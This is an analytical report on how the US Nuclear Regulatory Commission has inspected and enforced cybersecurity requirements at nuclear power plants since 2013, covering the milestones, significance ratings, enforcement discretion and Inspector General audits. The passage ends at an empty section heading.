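# Cybersecurity inspections and enforcement at US nuclear power plants since 2013

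## The cybersecurity rule and how an inspection becomes a finding

Nuclear power plants depend on digital equipment, such as transmitters that measure pressure, controllers that start pumps and generators, and the computer that runs the site's alarms and gates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects US plants. Since 2013, its inspectors have checked whether the companies that operate the plants, called licensees, protect this equipment against cyber attack. The country had 55 operating plants with 94 reactors in January 2026, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). Inspectors read documents, interview staff and conduct walkdowns, which are tours of the plant to compare installed equipment with its paperwork. Anyone auditing the security of an AI laboratory would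 also have to ask how much such methods can establish about resistance to a real attacker.

### Origin of the rule

The NRC first set cyber requirements in security orders sent to the plants in 2002 and 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2005 it supported a voluntary programme that the industry ran under NEI 04-04, a document from the industry's association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). *Lessons Learned During Milestones 1-7 Cybersecurity Inspections of Nuclear Power Plants*, by the NRC cybersecurity specialist Lawson-Jenkins, describes both steps as forerunners of the binding rule. In 2007, before the rule was issued, the NRC added cyber attack to the design basis threat, the adversary against which a plant must be able to defend itself.

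The cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, followed in 2009. It gave existing plants until 23 November of that year to submit a cybersecurity plan (eCFR, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*), but set no deadline for the protections to be working. Each licensee proposed a schedule and the NRC approved it, so the inspections came in two waves, one for seven interim milestones due at the end of 2012 and another for full implementation, generally due by the end of 2017.

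The rule requires a licensee to provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyber attacks up to and including the design basis threat. In a decision on a 2016 staff paper about force-on-force exercises (mock armed assaults on plants), the Commission, which heads the NRC, held that high assurance is equivalent to "reasonable assurance" for deciding how much regulation is appropriate. NRC's *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* (2023), a guide on reporting cyber incidents, applies that reading to the cybersecurity rule. The newer rule for plants licensed under Part 53, a separate part of the regulations, uses the words "reasonable assurance" itself, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. An inspector therefore looks for reasonable confidence that the plant is adequately protected,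 not proof that an attack would fail.

### The plan, the assets and the levels

Because the rule is general, each site has a cybersecurity plan that turns it into specific duties. The NRC approves the plan, and inspectors check the plant against it. Licensees could start from either of two templates, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), or NEI's NEI 08-09. The NRC accepted the sixth revision of NEI 08-09 a few months after the fifth, *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010). The NRC Office of the Inspector General counts 54 plants that used NEI 08-09 and one that used the NRC's guide. Both templates list 147 security controls, which are technical, operational or management safeguards such as malware protection, intrusion detection and the repair of known software flaws.

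The controls apply to critical digital assets, which are digital components of a critical system, meaning a system that performs or is associated with a safety, important-to-safety, security or emergency preparedness function. These assets range from a single digital pressure transmitter to the plant's security computer. Since a 2010 Commission decision, the rule has also covered equipment on the power-generating side of the plant that affects radiological safety. Lawson-Jenkins reports that licensees have identified thousands of critical digital assets. NEI petitioned in 2014 to narrow the rule's scope, and the NRC (2021) refused.

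Plants also sort their networks into security levels, with protective devices at the boundaries. The NRC's guide has five levels, according to Open Security Architecture's third-party summary, *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. The most important assets are in the top level, separated from the lower levels by a one-way device, often a data diode. The diode's hardware only passes data outward, so an engineer at an office computer can read a reactor's temperatures but cannot send anything back.

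Someone still has to update the isolated equipment, using a laptop or a memory stick. Lawson-Jenkins points out that portable devices bypass the air gap that protects most critical digital assets. The plant's defence then depends largely on procedure.

### One missed scan, followed through the process

In a hypothetical case, a technician connects a maintenance laptop to the digital controller of an emergency diesel generator to load new settings. The plant's plan requires the laptop to be scanned for malware first. Some months later, NRC inspectors arrive for their week on site, about 120 days after they began requesting documents. One of them compares the maintenance record with the scanning station's log and finds no record of a scan.

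The inspector now has an "issue of concern", and NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026) set out how the agency may handle it. If the technician may have skipped the scan on purpose, the agency's investigators gather the facts and its lawyers decide whether the violation was wilful. If somebody gave the NRC a false scan record, the violation interfered with regulation, and the NRC handles it through "traditional enforcement", which uses severity levels from IV up to I and can end in a fine. The NRC handles violations with actual safety consequences the same way. It may also exercise enforcement discretion, which means reducing or withholding action, as it did for good-faith efforts in the inspections of 2013 to 2015. A violation that receives discretion is not assessed as a performance deficiency, so it does not add to the number of findings even if the gap in protection was real.

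If none of this applies, the inspector decides whether the missed scan reflects a performance deficiency. It does if the licensee failed to meet a requirement or a self-imposed standard and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. Both conditions hold here. The deficiency is the failure to follow the scanning procedure, not the unscanned laptop, because the NRC defines a deficiency as the immediate cause of a bad condition. If the laptop had passed a proper scan while carrying malware that no scanner could recognise, there would probably be no deficiency.

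#### More than minor

A performance deficiency becomes a finding only if it is more than minor. For most of the period since 2013, inspectors decided this by broad judgement. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2023), the last version of the older test, they considered whether the deficiency could be a precursor to a significant event, whether it could lead to a more significant safety concern if left uncorrected, and whether it had adversely affected the objective of one of the seven "cornerstones", the areas in which the NRC assesses plants. Inspectors were ordinarily supposed to treat a human error as isolated unless there was evidence that it might recur. A technician's forgetting the scan once might therefore be minor, while a procedure that omitted the scan would not be. The NRC acknowledged in the same chapter that different inspectors would reach somewhat different answers.

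A new test for whether a performance deficiency is more than minor took effect on 18 May 2026. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the stated aim is to make decisions more objective and consistent. The questions for cyber issues are now in NRC's *Cybersecurity Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026). A deficiency is more than minor if a control was degraded, failed or missing and this substantively reduced the asset's layered protection. It is also more than minor if it called for countermeasures and the licensee's were absent or insufficient. Finally, it is more than minor if several controls on one asset failed, or one control that serves several assets failed, and nothing in place substantially mitigates the effect.

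In the NRC's worked example, missing one or two password changes in a single cycle is likely minor if a management programme exists, but missing the same asset's change over several cycles is not. By analogy, one missed scan on one laptop could well be minor. Running the scanning station without current malware signatures would not be, because many assets rely on it.

The licensee must correct a minor violation like any other. But NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) confirms that inspectors do not routinely document minor violations in their reports, so most such violations do not appear in the record.

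#### Rating significance without a probability

If the technician had skipped the scan on every visit to several controllers for a year, and the inspector had a finding, the next step would be to give it a colour. Green means very low significance, and white, yellow and red mark increasing significance.

The NRC can estimate how much a faulty pump raises the yearly chance of reactor core damage, because engineers have measured how often pumps fail. No such rate exists for deliberate attacks, so the NRC assumes an attack and assesses what it could achieve, using what its *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026) calls qualitative criteria. Analysts may add an estimate of core damage probability for a safety function, but that estimate assumes the equipment has been lost and does not include the probability of an attack.

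The inspector works through four steps, and the finding can drop out as green at each of them.

The inspector first checks whether an attacker could reach the asset through physical access, the supply chain, a portable device, a cable or a wireless link. A laptop that can communicate with the controller is a possible pathway. The inspector may rule it out if the controller does not mount drives or install drivers automatically, the licensee has removed software that the controller does not need, and only controlled, authorised and traceable devices may connect. Oddly, the conditions for memory sticks and other media also include cleaning to stop malware from crossing over, but the conditions for laptops do not. On the wording, an inspector could find that every scan of a laptop was missing and still conclude that there was no pathway.

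If there is one, the inspector looks for an exploitable vulnerability in the asset. A commercial operating system without the latest patches counts as having known vulnerabilities, though not all of them are exploitable in a given setting. The inspector then checks whether the licensee has placed its detection where it would notice the attack in time, keeps its malware signatures current, has trained responders available around the clock and tests its procedures. A "no" on any of these leads to a detailed assessment rather than an automatic failure. Finally, the inspector judges whether mitigation would be too slow or ineffective to prevent harm to the function.

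A finding can be rated above green only if it passes all four steps. The inspector skips these steps if a real attack has already harmed a function. For safety functions, the colour then depends on how much of the plant the attack would disable.

| What the attack would affect | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | Loss of off-site power or of emergency AC power | Station blackout | Blackout that also prevents safe shutdown |
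| Reactor protection system | Some adverse effect on its function | System cannot do its job | Reactor fails to shut down when a disturbance demands it |
| Other risk-significant systems | One system lost | Two lost | Three or more lost |

If malware from the laptop could disable the plant's whole emergency power supply, the finding would be at least white. If a second generator with an unaffected controller could still supply emergency power, the first row would not apply and the inspector would move down the table.

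The NRC assesses weaknesses in security functions, such as alarms and gates, on a separate chart that combines the likelihood that an adversary could find and exploit the weakness with its effect on the site's physical protection. The NRC treats emergency preparedness most leniently. A weakness there stays green unless an actual cyber attack caused the loss of a planning function during a real emergency or an exercise. The NRC reasons that the licensee could still identify and correct the problem before it did harm. This is a defensible way to allocate regulatory attention, but it makes green a poor measure of how exposed the emergency systems were.

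The NRC rates a weakness green when detection and mitigation are adequate, on the grounds that there is "no potential for an adverse impact to occur". For a hypothetical attack, this depends on the inspector's judgement that the alarms would sound and the responders would act in time. Inspectors are not allowed to combine several deficiencies into one finding of greater significance. When the same fault recurs across many assets, they record a single finding and rate it by the worst instance, so a green finding can cover one badly configured device or fifty.

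#### Violation and correction

After the site visit, the Security Issues Forum, an internal NRC meeting, reviews the proposed findings so that sites are treated similarly. The NRC issues the inspection report within 45 days of the inspection's end. The missed scans breached the plan, which binds the licensee, so the finding includes a violation. A failure to meet a purely self-imposed standard can be a finding without a violation. A violation tied to a green finding normally becomes a non-cited violation, according to NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024). The report records it, but the licensee receives no formal notice.

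A licensee can avoid a notice of violation for a green finding by entering the problem in its corrective action program, the plant's system for logging faults and tracking repairs, and restoring compliance. It might retrain technicians, scan the laptops and examine the controllers for malware. The NRC's *Power Reactor Inspection Reports* (2026) directs inspectors to describe the corrective actions taken and cite the licensee's tracking number. If the licensee fails to restore compliance within a reasonable time, the NRC can issue the notice. A finding that inspectors cannot settle as green goes to a review panel, and a violation tied to a white, yellow or red finding normally brings a notice. Even then, the NRC does not normally impose civil penalties for findings rated by colour.

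The NRC stops work on some issues before they get that far. Managers can close an issue without deciding whether there was a violation if it is unclear whether a requirement applies, the issue could be no worse than green, and settling it would take considerable staff time. Until recently this option covered unresolved questions about a plant's licensing basis. The 2026 NRC chapter extends it to ambiguity about the design basis and about whether requirements or the licensee's own standards apply. The parties have long argued over which assets are critical, so this change could remove a fair number of disputes from the record.

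### What the public can see

The public could not read the NRC's criteria for rating a cyber finding until 8 May 2026, although a general account of the method had been public since January 2022. The NRC issued the criteria in January 2013 and revised them in August 2017, after the milestone inspections, but marked them "Official Use Only – Security-Related Information" until *Change Notice 26-021* (2026) lifted the restriction. The revision history lists no substantive change between August 2017 and May 2026. Its May 2026 entry mentions only the public release and the test for whether an issue is more than minor. The four steps and the colour table are therefore probably close to what inspectors used during and after the full-implementation inspections.

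The NRC withholds the body of a security inspection report, which describes the weakness, the equipment and the repair, to avoid helping attackers. It publishes a cover letter, and on its public pages for each plant it discloses only whether a security finding was green or greater than green, a category that combines white, yellow and red.

The NRC publishes an annual report to Congress, NUREG-1885, on the results of its security inspections. The public edition gives the total number of inspections across the fleet that year and the number of findings they produced, grouped by broad level of significance. These totals leave out minor violations and violations under enforcement discretion that never became findings, and they do not show how many assets each finding involved. A resident near a plant might learn from a cover letter that inspectors had recorded a green non-cited violation, but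 would be unable to find out whether it concerned a year of unscanned laptops or two late password changes.

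## 2013–2015: inspections of the seven interim milestones

Licensees proposed widely varying dates for fully implementing the cybersecurity rule because their plants had different operational and technical problems to solve. NRC staff and the industry therefore worked out seven interim milestones to give every plant an acceptable level of protection, according to NRC's *Description of Milestones 1–8 of 10 CFR 73.54 Implementation*. Full implementation became Milestone 8. All licensees committed to complete Milestones 1 to 7 by 31 December 2012, and inspectors began checking them in January 2013.

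The interim steps gave priority to the main routes of attack and the digital assets that posed the greatest risk, according to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2013. Licensees could hardly have done everything at once, since a plant with 1,000 critical digital assets and 147 security controls to consider for each faced up to 147,000 decisions.

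The schedule was binding, so inspectors could enforce it. The NRC's *Donald C. Cook Nuclear Power Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2015), a letter requesting documents for an inspection, describes how the schedule became binding at that Michigan plant. NEI wrote a template for the schedule in January 2011 and revised it in February. Cook's owner, Indiana Michigan Power, adapted the template and submitted its cybersecurity plan and schedule in April. In July the NRC approved both and amended the plant's licences to require the company to implement the whole plan.

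Inspectors checked each plant against milestone terms that its licensee had proposed and could still renegotiate. In August 2012 the NRC corrected its own account of what Milestone 6 covered at Cook. The licensee then asked to narrow that milestone to technical controls only, and the NRC agreed on 13 December, 18 days before the deadline. The NRC later approved a new date for Milestone 8.

### What each milestone required

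Milestone 1 was to set up a cybersecurity assessment team to oversee the programme. The team was supposed to include staff from operations, security, engineering, information technology, digital instrumentation and control, and emergency preparedness. The mix matters because a network specialist may not know what a controller does to the reactor, and an operator may not know how someone could subvert it. The NRC asked Cook for the procedures that established the team, a list of its members and their responsibilities, and the qualifications they needed. It also asked for proof that each member was qualified, such as a CV, training records or an industry certificate. An inspector could confirm all of this from documents, but could assess the team's judgement only from its later decisions.

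Milestone 2 was to identify and document the plant's critical systems and critical digital assets. Cook had to supply lists of all its plant systems and all its digital assets, including those it had judged not to be critical, and the procedure it had used to classify them. An inspector could then ask why Cook had classified a particular device as not critical. A device that nobody at the plant had recognised as digital would be on neither list, and the inspector would have to notice it in a drawing or during a walkdown.

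Milestone 3 was to install protective devices between the plant's security levels, to block or restrict communication from a lower level to a higher one. A licensee could use firewalls, which filter traffic according to rules, or one-way devices such as data diodes. The NRC asked Cook for diagrams of the levels, the location of its one-way device and details of how it was installed. Cook also had to explain any departure from its plan and show how it was tracking the correction. Inspectors can check this milestone physically more easily than most, because they can look at a diode and follow its cables, but finding a second, undocumented connection elsewhere in the plant is much harder.

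Milestone 4 was to control the thumb drives, laptops and other portable devices that staff use to maintain and test critical digital assets. Cook had to send its procedures and any training material or promotional literature it had distributed to staff. The procedures alone would not have shown whether a technician had skipped a scan, but the NRC did not ask in advance for scan logs or other records of how staff had actually used the devices. Inspectors could request more documents once they were on site.

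Milestone 5 called for licensees to watch for tampering. They could have security officers check equipment on their rounds, apply tape that shows when someone has opened a cabinet, or observe workers under their insider mitigation programmes, which guard against employees who might misuse their access. The NRC again requested the procedures and the training material. Inspectors could check the tape during a walkdown, but the value of the rounds depended on whether officers would recognise something out of place on digital equipment.

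Milestone 6 was to apply security controls to the small set of assets that could impair the design function of critical safety equipment. At Cook, inspectors used the plant's target sets to examine this work. A target set is a minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to significant core damage or expose spent fuel, barring extraordinary action by the operators. For each asset the inspectors selected, Cook had to account for every technical control in NEI 08-09. It had to produce the procedure for each control it had implemented and document why any alternative was acceptable. If it decided a control was unnecessary, it needed an analysis showing that the route of attack did not exist. For example, a transmitter with no port for removable media might not need a control on such media.

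Milestone 7 was to begin monitoring those assets and assessing whether their controls worked. The NRC asked Cook for "objective evidence" that each implemented control was effective, and for the procedures and results of its vulnerability scans, which search equipment for known weaknesses. This item came closest on the list to addressing whether the plant could withstand an attack, but the licensee supplied the evidence. The NRC announced no scans or simulated attacks by its own inspectors.

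### Two weeks on site

The NRC conducted the inspections under Temporary Instruction 2201/004, which it had written for them and tested in pilot inspections. Teams from its four regional offices inspected the plants with support from headquarters staff and cybersecurity contractors. They spent two separate weeks at each plant, and an inspection took about 64 hours, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspection Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014).

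The Cook team had two NRC inspectors and a contractor. If the 64 hours covered both inspectors' work, each had about four working days for the seven milestones.

The NRC wrote to Cook on 24 February 2015 and asked for the first set of documents by 8 June. Cook had to put the documents for each milestone in a separate folder and mark each one as not started, in progress or completed. These categories are odd because the work was due at the end of 2012, but they may have been standard wording. The NRC also requested the plant's safety analysis report, its technical specifications, and the drawings and lesson plans that Cook used to train operators on its critical systems. These would help an inspector understand what a system does, and therefore what an attacker could achieve by interfering with it.

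The first week on site, 22 to 26 June, was for gathering information. Cook's staff had to present the cybersecurity plan, the critical systems and their assets, and discuss any related planned modifications. They also had to be ready to lead a walkdown of the plant's cyber architecture, covering assets for safety, security and emergency preparedness. In its letter, the NRC asked for an organisation chart, a telephone list and access to knowledgeable staff so that inspectors could question people as issues came up, and it scheduled no formal interviews.

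The inspectors returned from 6 to 10 July to follow up and verify what they had learned. Each day that week, Cook's staff had to give each inspector a list of that inspector's open questions and document requests, with the status of each. Normally, a team presented any tentative findings to the licensee before leaving and then submitted them to the Security Issues Forum.

The NRC described the inspection as a "programmatic level review and verification". In practice, inspectors mainly checked that the parts of the programme existed and matched the plan. The licensee knew the dates more than four months ahead and prepared most of the material. This approach works well for examining a network design or a list of assets, which takes a long time to produce and is hard to fake at short notice, but less well for finding out how technicians handle memory sticks in their routine work.

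The inspections were also narrower than the milestones. Milestone 2 required licensees to identify critical assets across safety, security and emergency preparedness, but at the time of the audit inspectors examined only a sample of those associated with target sets. Some NRC staff told the auditors that they did not understand the basis for the sampling method. Others said that the choice of assets depended considerably on professional judgement and the time available. Two plants with equally good programmes could therefore have received different numbers of violations, depending on which assets the inspectors chose.

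### What the inspectors found

Most inspections found several violations of very low significance, and none found a significant one. The NRC gave this summary in its annual reports to Congress for each year from 2013 to 2016. Because the NRC withholds the body of each inspection report, the best public guide to the violations is the presentation by Lawson-Jenkins. Lawson-Jenkins describes the lessons of the inspections as needs for better guidance and does not count the violations, so the presentation shows which problems recurred but not how often.

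One problem was that some licensees had not identified all their digital assets. A licensee needed to know how a device performed its function, and what hardware, software and firmware (the software built into a device) an attacker could exploit. It also had to consider risks from outside the device, such as the tools technicians used to maintain and test it, or a vendor's website that might be carrying malware. A plant could have listed a pump controller correctly but overlooked the test set that technicians plugged into it. Such gaps affected the later milestones, because a plant would not protect or monitor an asset it had not identified.

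Licensees also had trouble selecting controls, because the same catalogue applied to thousands of very different assets. Lawson-Jenkins concluded that licensees first had to establish what an asset does and what a cyber attack could do to it. The industry and the NRC later wrote guidance to cut the number of control assessments.

The first difficulty with portable devices was defining them. A technician whose calibration tool stores data, for instance, needs to know whether the rules for mobile devices apply to it. Lawson-Jenkins also saw a need for guidance on handling the devices securely and on moving vendor files to the memory stick that a technician would insert into a critical asset. Because portable devices bypass the air gap, a plant with a properly installed data diode could meet Milestone 3 and still be exposed through weaknesses in Milestone 4.

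The last problem was that licensees could not readily show that their controls were effective. Lawson-Jenkins gives an example of the kind of statement that a licensee should be able to support, namely that an asset in a vital area of the plant "is effectively protected from malware". The supporting evidence is that the plant has implemented six controls:

- intrusion detection on the device
- repair of known software flaws
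- protection against malicious code
- checks that security functions work
- security alerts and advisories
- checks on the integrity of software and information

This is better than a bare assertion, and the check on security functions involves some testing, but most of the evidence shows only that safeguards are present. A plant could have all six and still miss an attack that its detection software did not recognise. The example suggests that even an answer the NRC considered good fell well short of a performance test, in which testers run a realistic attack to see whether the defences work.

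#### The counts

The NRC reported that it completed 20 cyber inspections in 2013, while the Inspector General's auditors counted 21 as of December. For the following year, the NRC reported 22 inspections "by the end of CY 2014". This figure probably covers 2014 alone, which would bring the total to about 42. If it were instead a running total since January 2013, the NRC would have done only two inspections in 2014 and left at least 33 for 2015, judging by the 55 plants operating in 2026. The NRC completed the remaining interim inspections by the end of 2015.

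The NRC never published the number of cyber violations, but its description implies a rough minimum for 2013. If "most" of the 20 inspections means at least 11, and "several" violations means at least three per inspection, inspectors found at least 33. For comparison, that year's 23 force-on-force inspections produced 24 findings.

Almost none of the cyber violations entered the published totals. For 2015, the NRC reported 108 findings from 205 security inspections at power reactors, not counting force-on-force inspections, and rated all but one as having very low significance. It noted in a footnote that the table excluded most of that year's cyber findings. Some may therefore be among the 108, but the report does not identify them. For 2016, the NRC reported 128 findings from 189 inspections. The interim inspections had ended by then and the full-implementation inspections had not begun,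 so this total is of little use for assessing cybersecurity.

### Good-faith discretion

The NRC left the violations out because it had used enforcement discretion. Its published reason for the discretion was that the requirements were new and licensees had demonstrated a "good-faith attempt" to implement them. At the time of the 2014 audit, the NRC sent every cyber finding through the Security Issues Forum, partly to make sure staff applied discretion properly.

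In its annual reports, the NRC did not define a good-faith attempt or say what would disqualify a licensee. It evidently applied discretion generously, and mentioned no exceptions among the violations it described for 2013 and 2014. For 2015, it applied discretion to "the majority" of cyber findings, so at least a few licensees may have failed to qualify, or their violations may have been of a kind that discretion did not cover.

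Licensees still had to correct the problems. From its 2014 report onwards, the NRC wrote that the industry was getting better at identifying problems and was working with the agency on solutions. According to the NRC's 2026 inspection procedure, the second of three phases before the current programme was a round of inspections to verify that licensees had corrected the deficiencies from Milestones 1 to 7. The cyber sections of the annual reports for 2013 to 2016 do not mention these inspections, and they include no figures on how many corrections were complete or how long they took.

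There was a good case for leniency at the start because the inspection rules were new to both sides. The NRC issued its method for rating cyber findings on 24 January 2013 (NRC, 2013), the same month inspections began. The NRC Office of the Inspector General heard that some early performance problems arose because the industry's guidance did not match the NRC's, or because licensees had misinterpreted key technical definitions. It would have been harsh to penalise a company for following a definition that the regulator had not made clear. Leniency may also have encouraged licensees to be open about problems, since they had less reason to play them down if they expected help.

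Under its Enforcement Policy, the NRC may allow a plant to keep operating despite a violation if the violation carries no significant risk and does not pose an undue risk to public health and safety. The policy is also meant to deter violations by emphasising the importance of compliance, and under it the NRC presumes that a plant is adequately protected if it complies with the requirements. When most inspections find several violations, that presumption is weaker and the NRC has to rely more on its judgement that each violation matters little.

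The licensees broke binding commitments and suffered no consequences, but the NRC's discretion spared them little more than an entry in the record. Without it, most of these violations would have become green findings with non-cited violations, which carry no fine and no formal notice. Green findings on their own do not bring additional inspections either, and a plant whose results are all green stays in the NRC category with the least oversight.

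The loss of that record is the more serious problem. The NRC could have published the number of violations that received discretion, by year and by milestone, without revealing a weakness at any particular plant. Instead it repeated nearly the same sentences each year. An outsider cannot tell whether the plants inspected in 2015, which had two more years to prepare and could learn from the earlier inspections, did better than those inspected in 2013. There is also no public baseline for the inspections of full implementation that began in 2017.

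The NRC's reason for discretion also became less convincing with time. In 2013 licensees were facing the first inspections under unfamiliar guidance. By 2015 the rule was six years old, the milestone deadline had passed more than two years earlier, and the NRC had inspected dozens of plants. Yet it was still excusing most violations on the grounds that the requirements were new. Some of the guidance problems that Lawson-Jenkins describes were still unresolved, which is a better argument for leniency in the later years than the rule's newness.

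### The Inspector General's 2014 audit

The NRC's Inspector General audited the programme from October 2013 to March 2014, while it was under way, and published a report on 7 May. Auditors interviewed managers and inspectors at headquarters and in all four regions, as well as industry representatives and licensee staff. They reviewed inspection reports and the NRC's contracts for technical support, and watched inspections at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois and the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Before the audit, they had attended inspector training at Idaho National Laboratory and observed two other inspections.

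The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the NRC had adequate management controls for the programme, so it made no recommendations. These controls included things such as organisational structure, delegation of authority, staffing, monitoring and communication. It supported this conclusion by noting that the NRC had developed the milestones with the industry, run pilot inspections, given inspectors preliminary training, issued further guidance and created a directorate to manage cybersecurity. The auditors assessed whether the NRC had organised its inspections properly, not whether the inspected plants could resist an attack or whether a different team would have found the same violations.

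The absence of recommendations is a little surprising, given the difficulties the auditors described. The NRC had allocated the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff to cyber inspections across its four regions. Regional inspectors also worked on other programmes, such as fire protection and physical security, and several had retired or become eligible to retire in 2013. Inspectors received initial cyber training in 2012, but the NRC had delayed a formal training programme, partly because it lacked funds. The auditors treated these mainly as challenges for Milestone 8, when inspectors would have to cover many more assets.

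The auditors took a similar view of sampling, writing that a sound method would reduce reliance on professional judgement and become especially important once the scope expanded. But inspectors were already choosing samples at the plants they visited in 2013 and 2014, and some did not understand the basis for the method. A recommendation could have required the NRC to report how it had resolved the problem. The NRC expected to have its formal training programme ready by the summer of 2015, a few months before the last milestone inspections ended.

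## 2017–2021: inspections of full implementation and the 2019 audit

Milestone 6, one of the interim milestones, had applied security controls to only a small set of a plant's digital assets, leaving most of the equipment for later. Milestone 8 required licensees to carry out the whole cybersecurity plan by addressing every control for every critical digital asset, including assets used for security and emergency preparedness. Most licensees had done this by the end of 2017. The NRC began inspecting full implementation in mid-2017 and was still doing so in 2021.

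### What Milestone 8 added

As under Milestone 6, a licensee could address a control without installing it, by using an alternative or documenting that the route of attack did not exist. NEI also wrote NEI 13-10, an NRC-approved guide that let licensees judge how significant an asset was before choosing its controls. According to Beardsley's *U.S. Cyber Security Experiences*, a conference paper by the chief of the NRC's cybersecurity branch, most critical digital assets fell into a lower class called "indirect" under this guide and needed only about 10 percent of the controls required for a safety or security asset.

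Without the guide, a plant with 1,000 critical digital assets faces up to 147,000 decisions. If it classifies 700 of those assets as indirect, the guide reduces the total by more than 60 percent, to 44,100 decisions for the 300 direct assets and about 10,300 for the indirect ones.

This made the work more manageable and let licensees concentrate on the equipment where an attack would do the most harm. It also made classification mistakes more serious. A licensee that wrongly classed a pump controller as indirect could leave it without nine-tenths of its security controls, even though the controller still appeared on the list of critical assets.

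Milestone 8 also covered parts of the programme that were not specific to individual devices. Before the inspections started, the NRC listed additional areas its inspectors would examine, including supply chain, data integrity, configuration changes, incident response and contingency planning. A licensee had to show, for instance, how it would keep tampered components out of the plant and how it would recover if one got in.

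The NRC and the industry held table-top exercises in 2016 and early 2017 to find the requirements most likely to cause trouble, and the industry wrote more guidance as a result. According to the NRC, some of this guidance, including addenda to NEI 08-09, came out while the inspections were under way. The first plants inspected therefore had less guidance than the later ones.

### How an inspection worked

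Inspectors used Inspection Procedure 71130.10P, a provisional procedure dated 15 May 2017. The NRC replaced it with a revised version, 71130.10, in September 2021 (NRC, 2021). The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) describes how the inspection teams worked.

Each team had two NRC inspectors and two contractors who advised them on cybersecurity. The inspectors had engineering backgrounds and understood what plant systems did, but relied on the contractors for much of the specialist knowledge of how someone might attack those systems. The team spent two separate weeks on site, plus time elsewhere planning the inspection, reading documents and writing the report.

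Inspectors began their work about 14 weeks before the inspection by requesting general documents about the programme and lists of the plant's critical digital assets. They chose their sample from these lists, which included only assets the licensee had identified as critical. The procedure set requirements for the sample's size and composition, and inspectors selected assets mainly on the basis of plant safety, using both numerical risk estimates and judgement. They might pick the digital controller of an emergency diesel generator, for example, because the plant depends on the generator when it loses outside power.

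A second request, closer to the visit, covered only the sampled systems and assets. For the diesel controller, the team would want the licensee's assessment of each security control. A third request listed the documents that had to be ready when the team arrived.

The NRC and the industry developed this sequence after delays in the early inspections. Some licensees had not fully understood what information the NRC wanted, and others did not have it in a usable form. Beardsley considers the new process a key reason later inspections ran smoothly.

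On site, inspectors reviewed the control assessments, interviewed the staff responsible and did walkdowns of the equipment. For the diesel controller, they might read that the licensee had locked the cabinet and disabled a spare port, ask an engineer why the remaining port needed no further protection, and then look at it. According to Beardsley's August 2018 slides, *Full Implementation Cyber Security Inspections*, the licensee had to demonstrate in its assessments that it knew the routes by which an attacker could reach the asset, and record clearly why any alternative control was good enough. Inspectors also paid attention to devices that protect many assets at once.

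The team then examined the boundaries between the plant's security levels. Some plants place a monitoring device immediately after a one-way device, in the next level down, to confirm that data flows in only one direction. Inspectors looked at how the licensee had configured such devices and sometimes reviewed their logs, but did not routinely do so for every boundary device. According to the slides, they also checked whether the licensee had protected the boundary devices and could detect attempts to bypass them.

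The rest of the inspection covered the programme as a whole. The team reviewed training, supply-chain management, monitoring and the documentation of assessments. It also reviewed tabletop drills for incident response, in which staff talk through how they would respond to an imagined attack. Such a drill can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to disconnect a system, but it does not test whether the plant's detection equipment would raise the alarm.

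The procedure covered every major area of a cybersecurity programme. According to the Utilities Service Alliance (USA), a group of companies that operate nuclear plants, the teams in practice concentrated on problems they had seen at earlier plants and on areas where the requirements were less well defined. This was a sensible use of two weeks, but it meant that a plant inspected in 2019 did not necessarily get the same inspection as one inspected in early 2018.

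### The schedule and the pandemic

The NRC expected the inspections to take two to three years, but they took about four. It tested the method in mid-2017 with two pilot inspections, at South Texas Project and at Monticello in Minnesota. Both plants were members of USA, which reported good results and no significant issues at either. The NRC and the industry then suspended inspections to review the lessons and make sure that the guidance and process were effective. The NRC (2017) also drew on comments from its regional offices and the industry when it revised its method for rating cyber findings that August.

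The NRC completed 18 inspections in 2018 and planned 24 for 2019 and 13 for 2020, which would have covered all 57 licensees. Beardsley warned that some inspections might move from 2019 to 2020. By 31 March 2019, the NRC had inspected 24 licensees in total.

The NRC then fell behind schedule, missing its target of 24 inspections in 2019, before the pandemic began. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2019 does not give the number of cyber inspections, but it can be estimated from the other years. The NRC had done 20 by the end of 2018, and it did 13 in 2020 and seven in 2021. That leaves about 17 for 2019, or slightly fewer if some plants closed before they were inspected. Around the end of 2019, Beardsley wrote that the programme was 70 percent complete, which suggests about 20 inspections that year.

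In 2020 the NRC still completed the 13 inspections in its original plan, but it did not clear the backlog. The remaining licensees had to wait until 2021 for their inspections, and the NRC planned to start routine cyber inspections in 2022.

During the pandemic, the NRC supplemented site visits with remote inspection, and tracked infection rates at each site and in the surrounding area before deciding whether to send inspectors. It continued this mix in 2021. Its public account covers security inspections generally, without details of how cyber teams divided their two weeks between remote and on-site work. The teams could have read assessments and interviewed engineers remotely without losing much, but tracing a cable behind a cabinet would have been harder.

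The NRC said its security inspections may have produced fewer findings in 2020 partly because inspectors spent less time on site. It also reported that inspections had shown no deterioration in licensees' physical security and cybersecurity programmes. That is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because inspectors who spend less time at a plant are less likely to notice deterioration.

In 2020, the NRC replaced 16 of its mock armed assaults with smaller drills and acknowledged that the drills were too limited to establish whether a site's overall defence was effective. It did not attach a similar caveat to that year's cyber results.

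### What inspectors found

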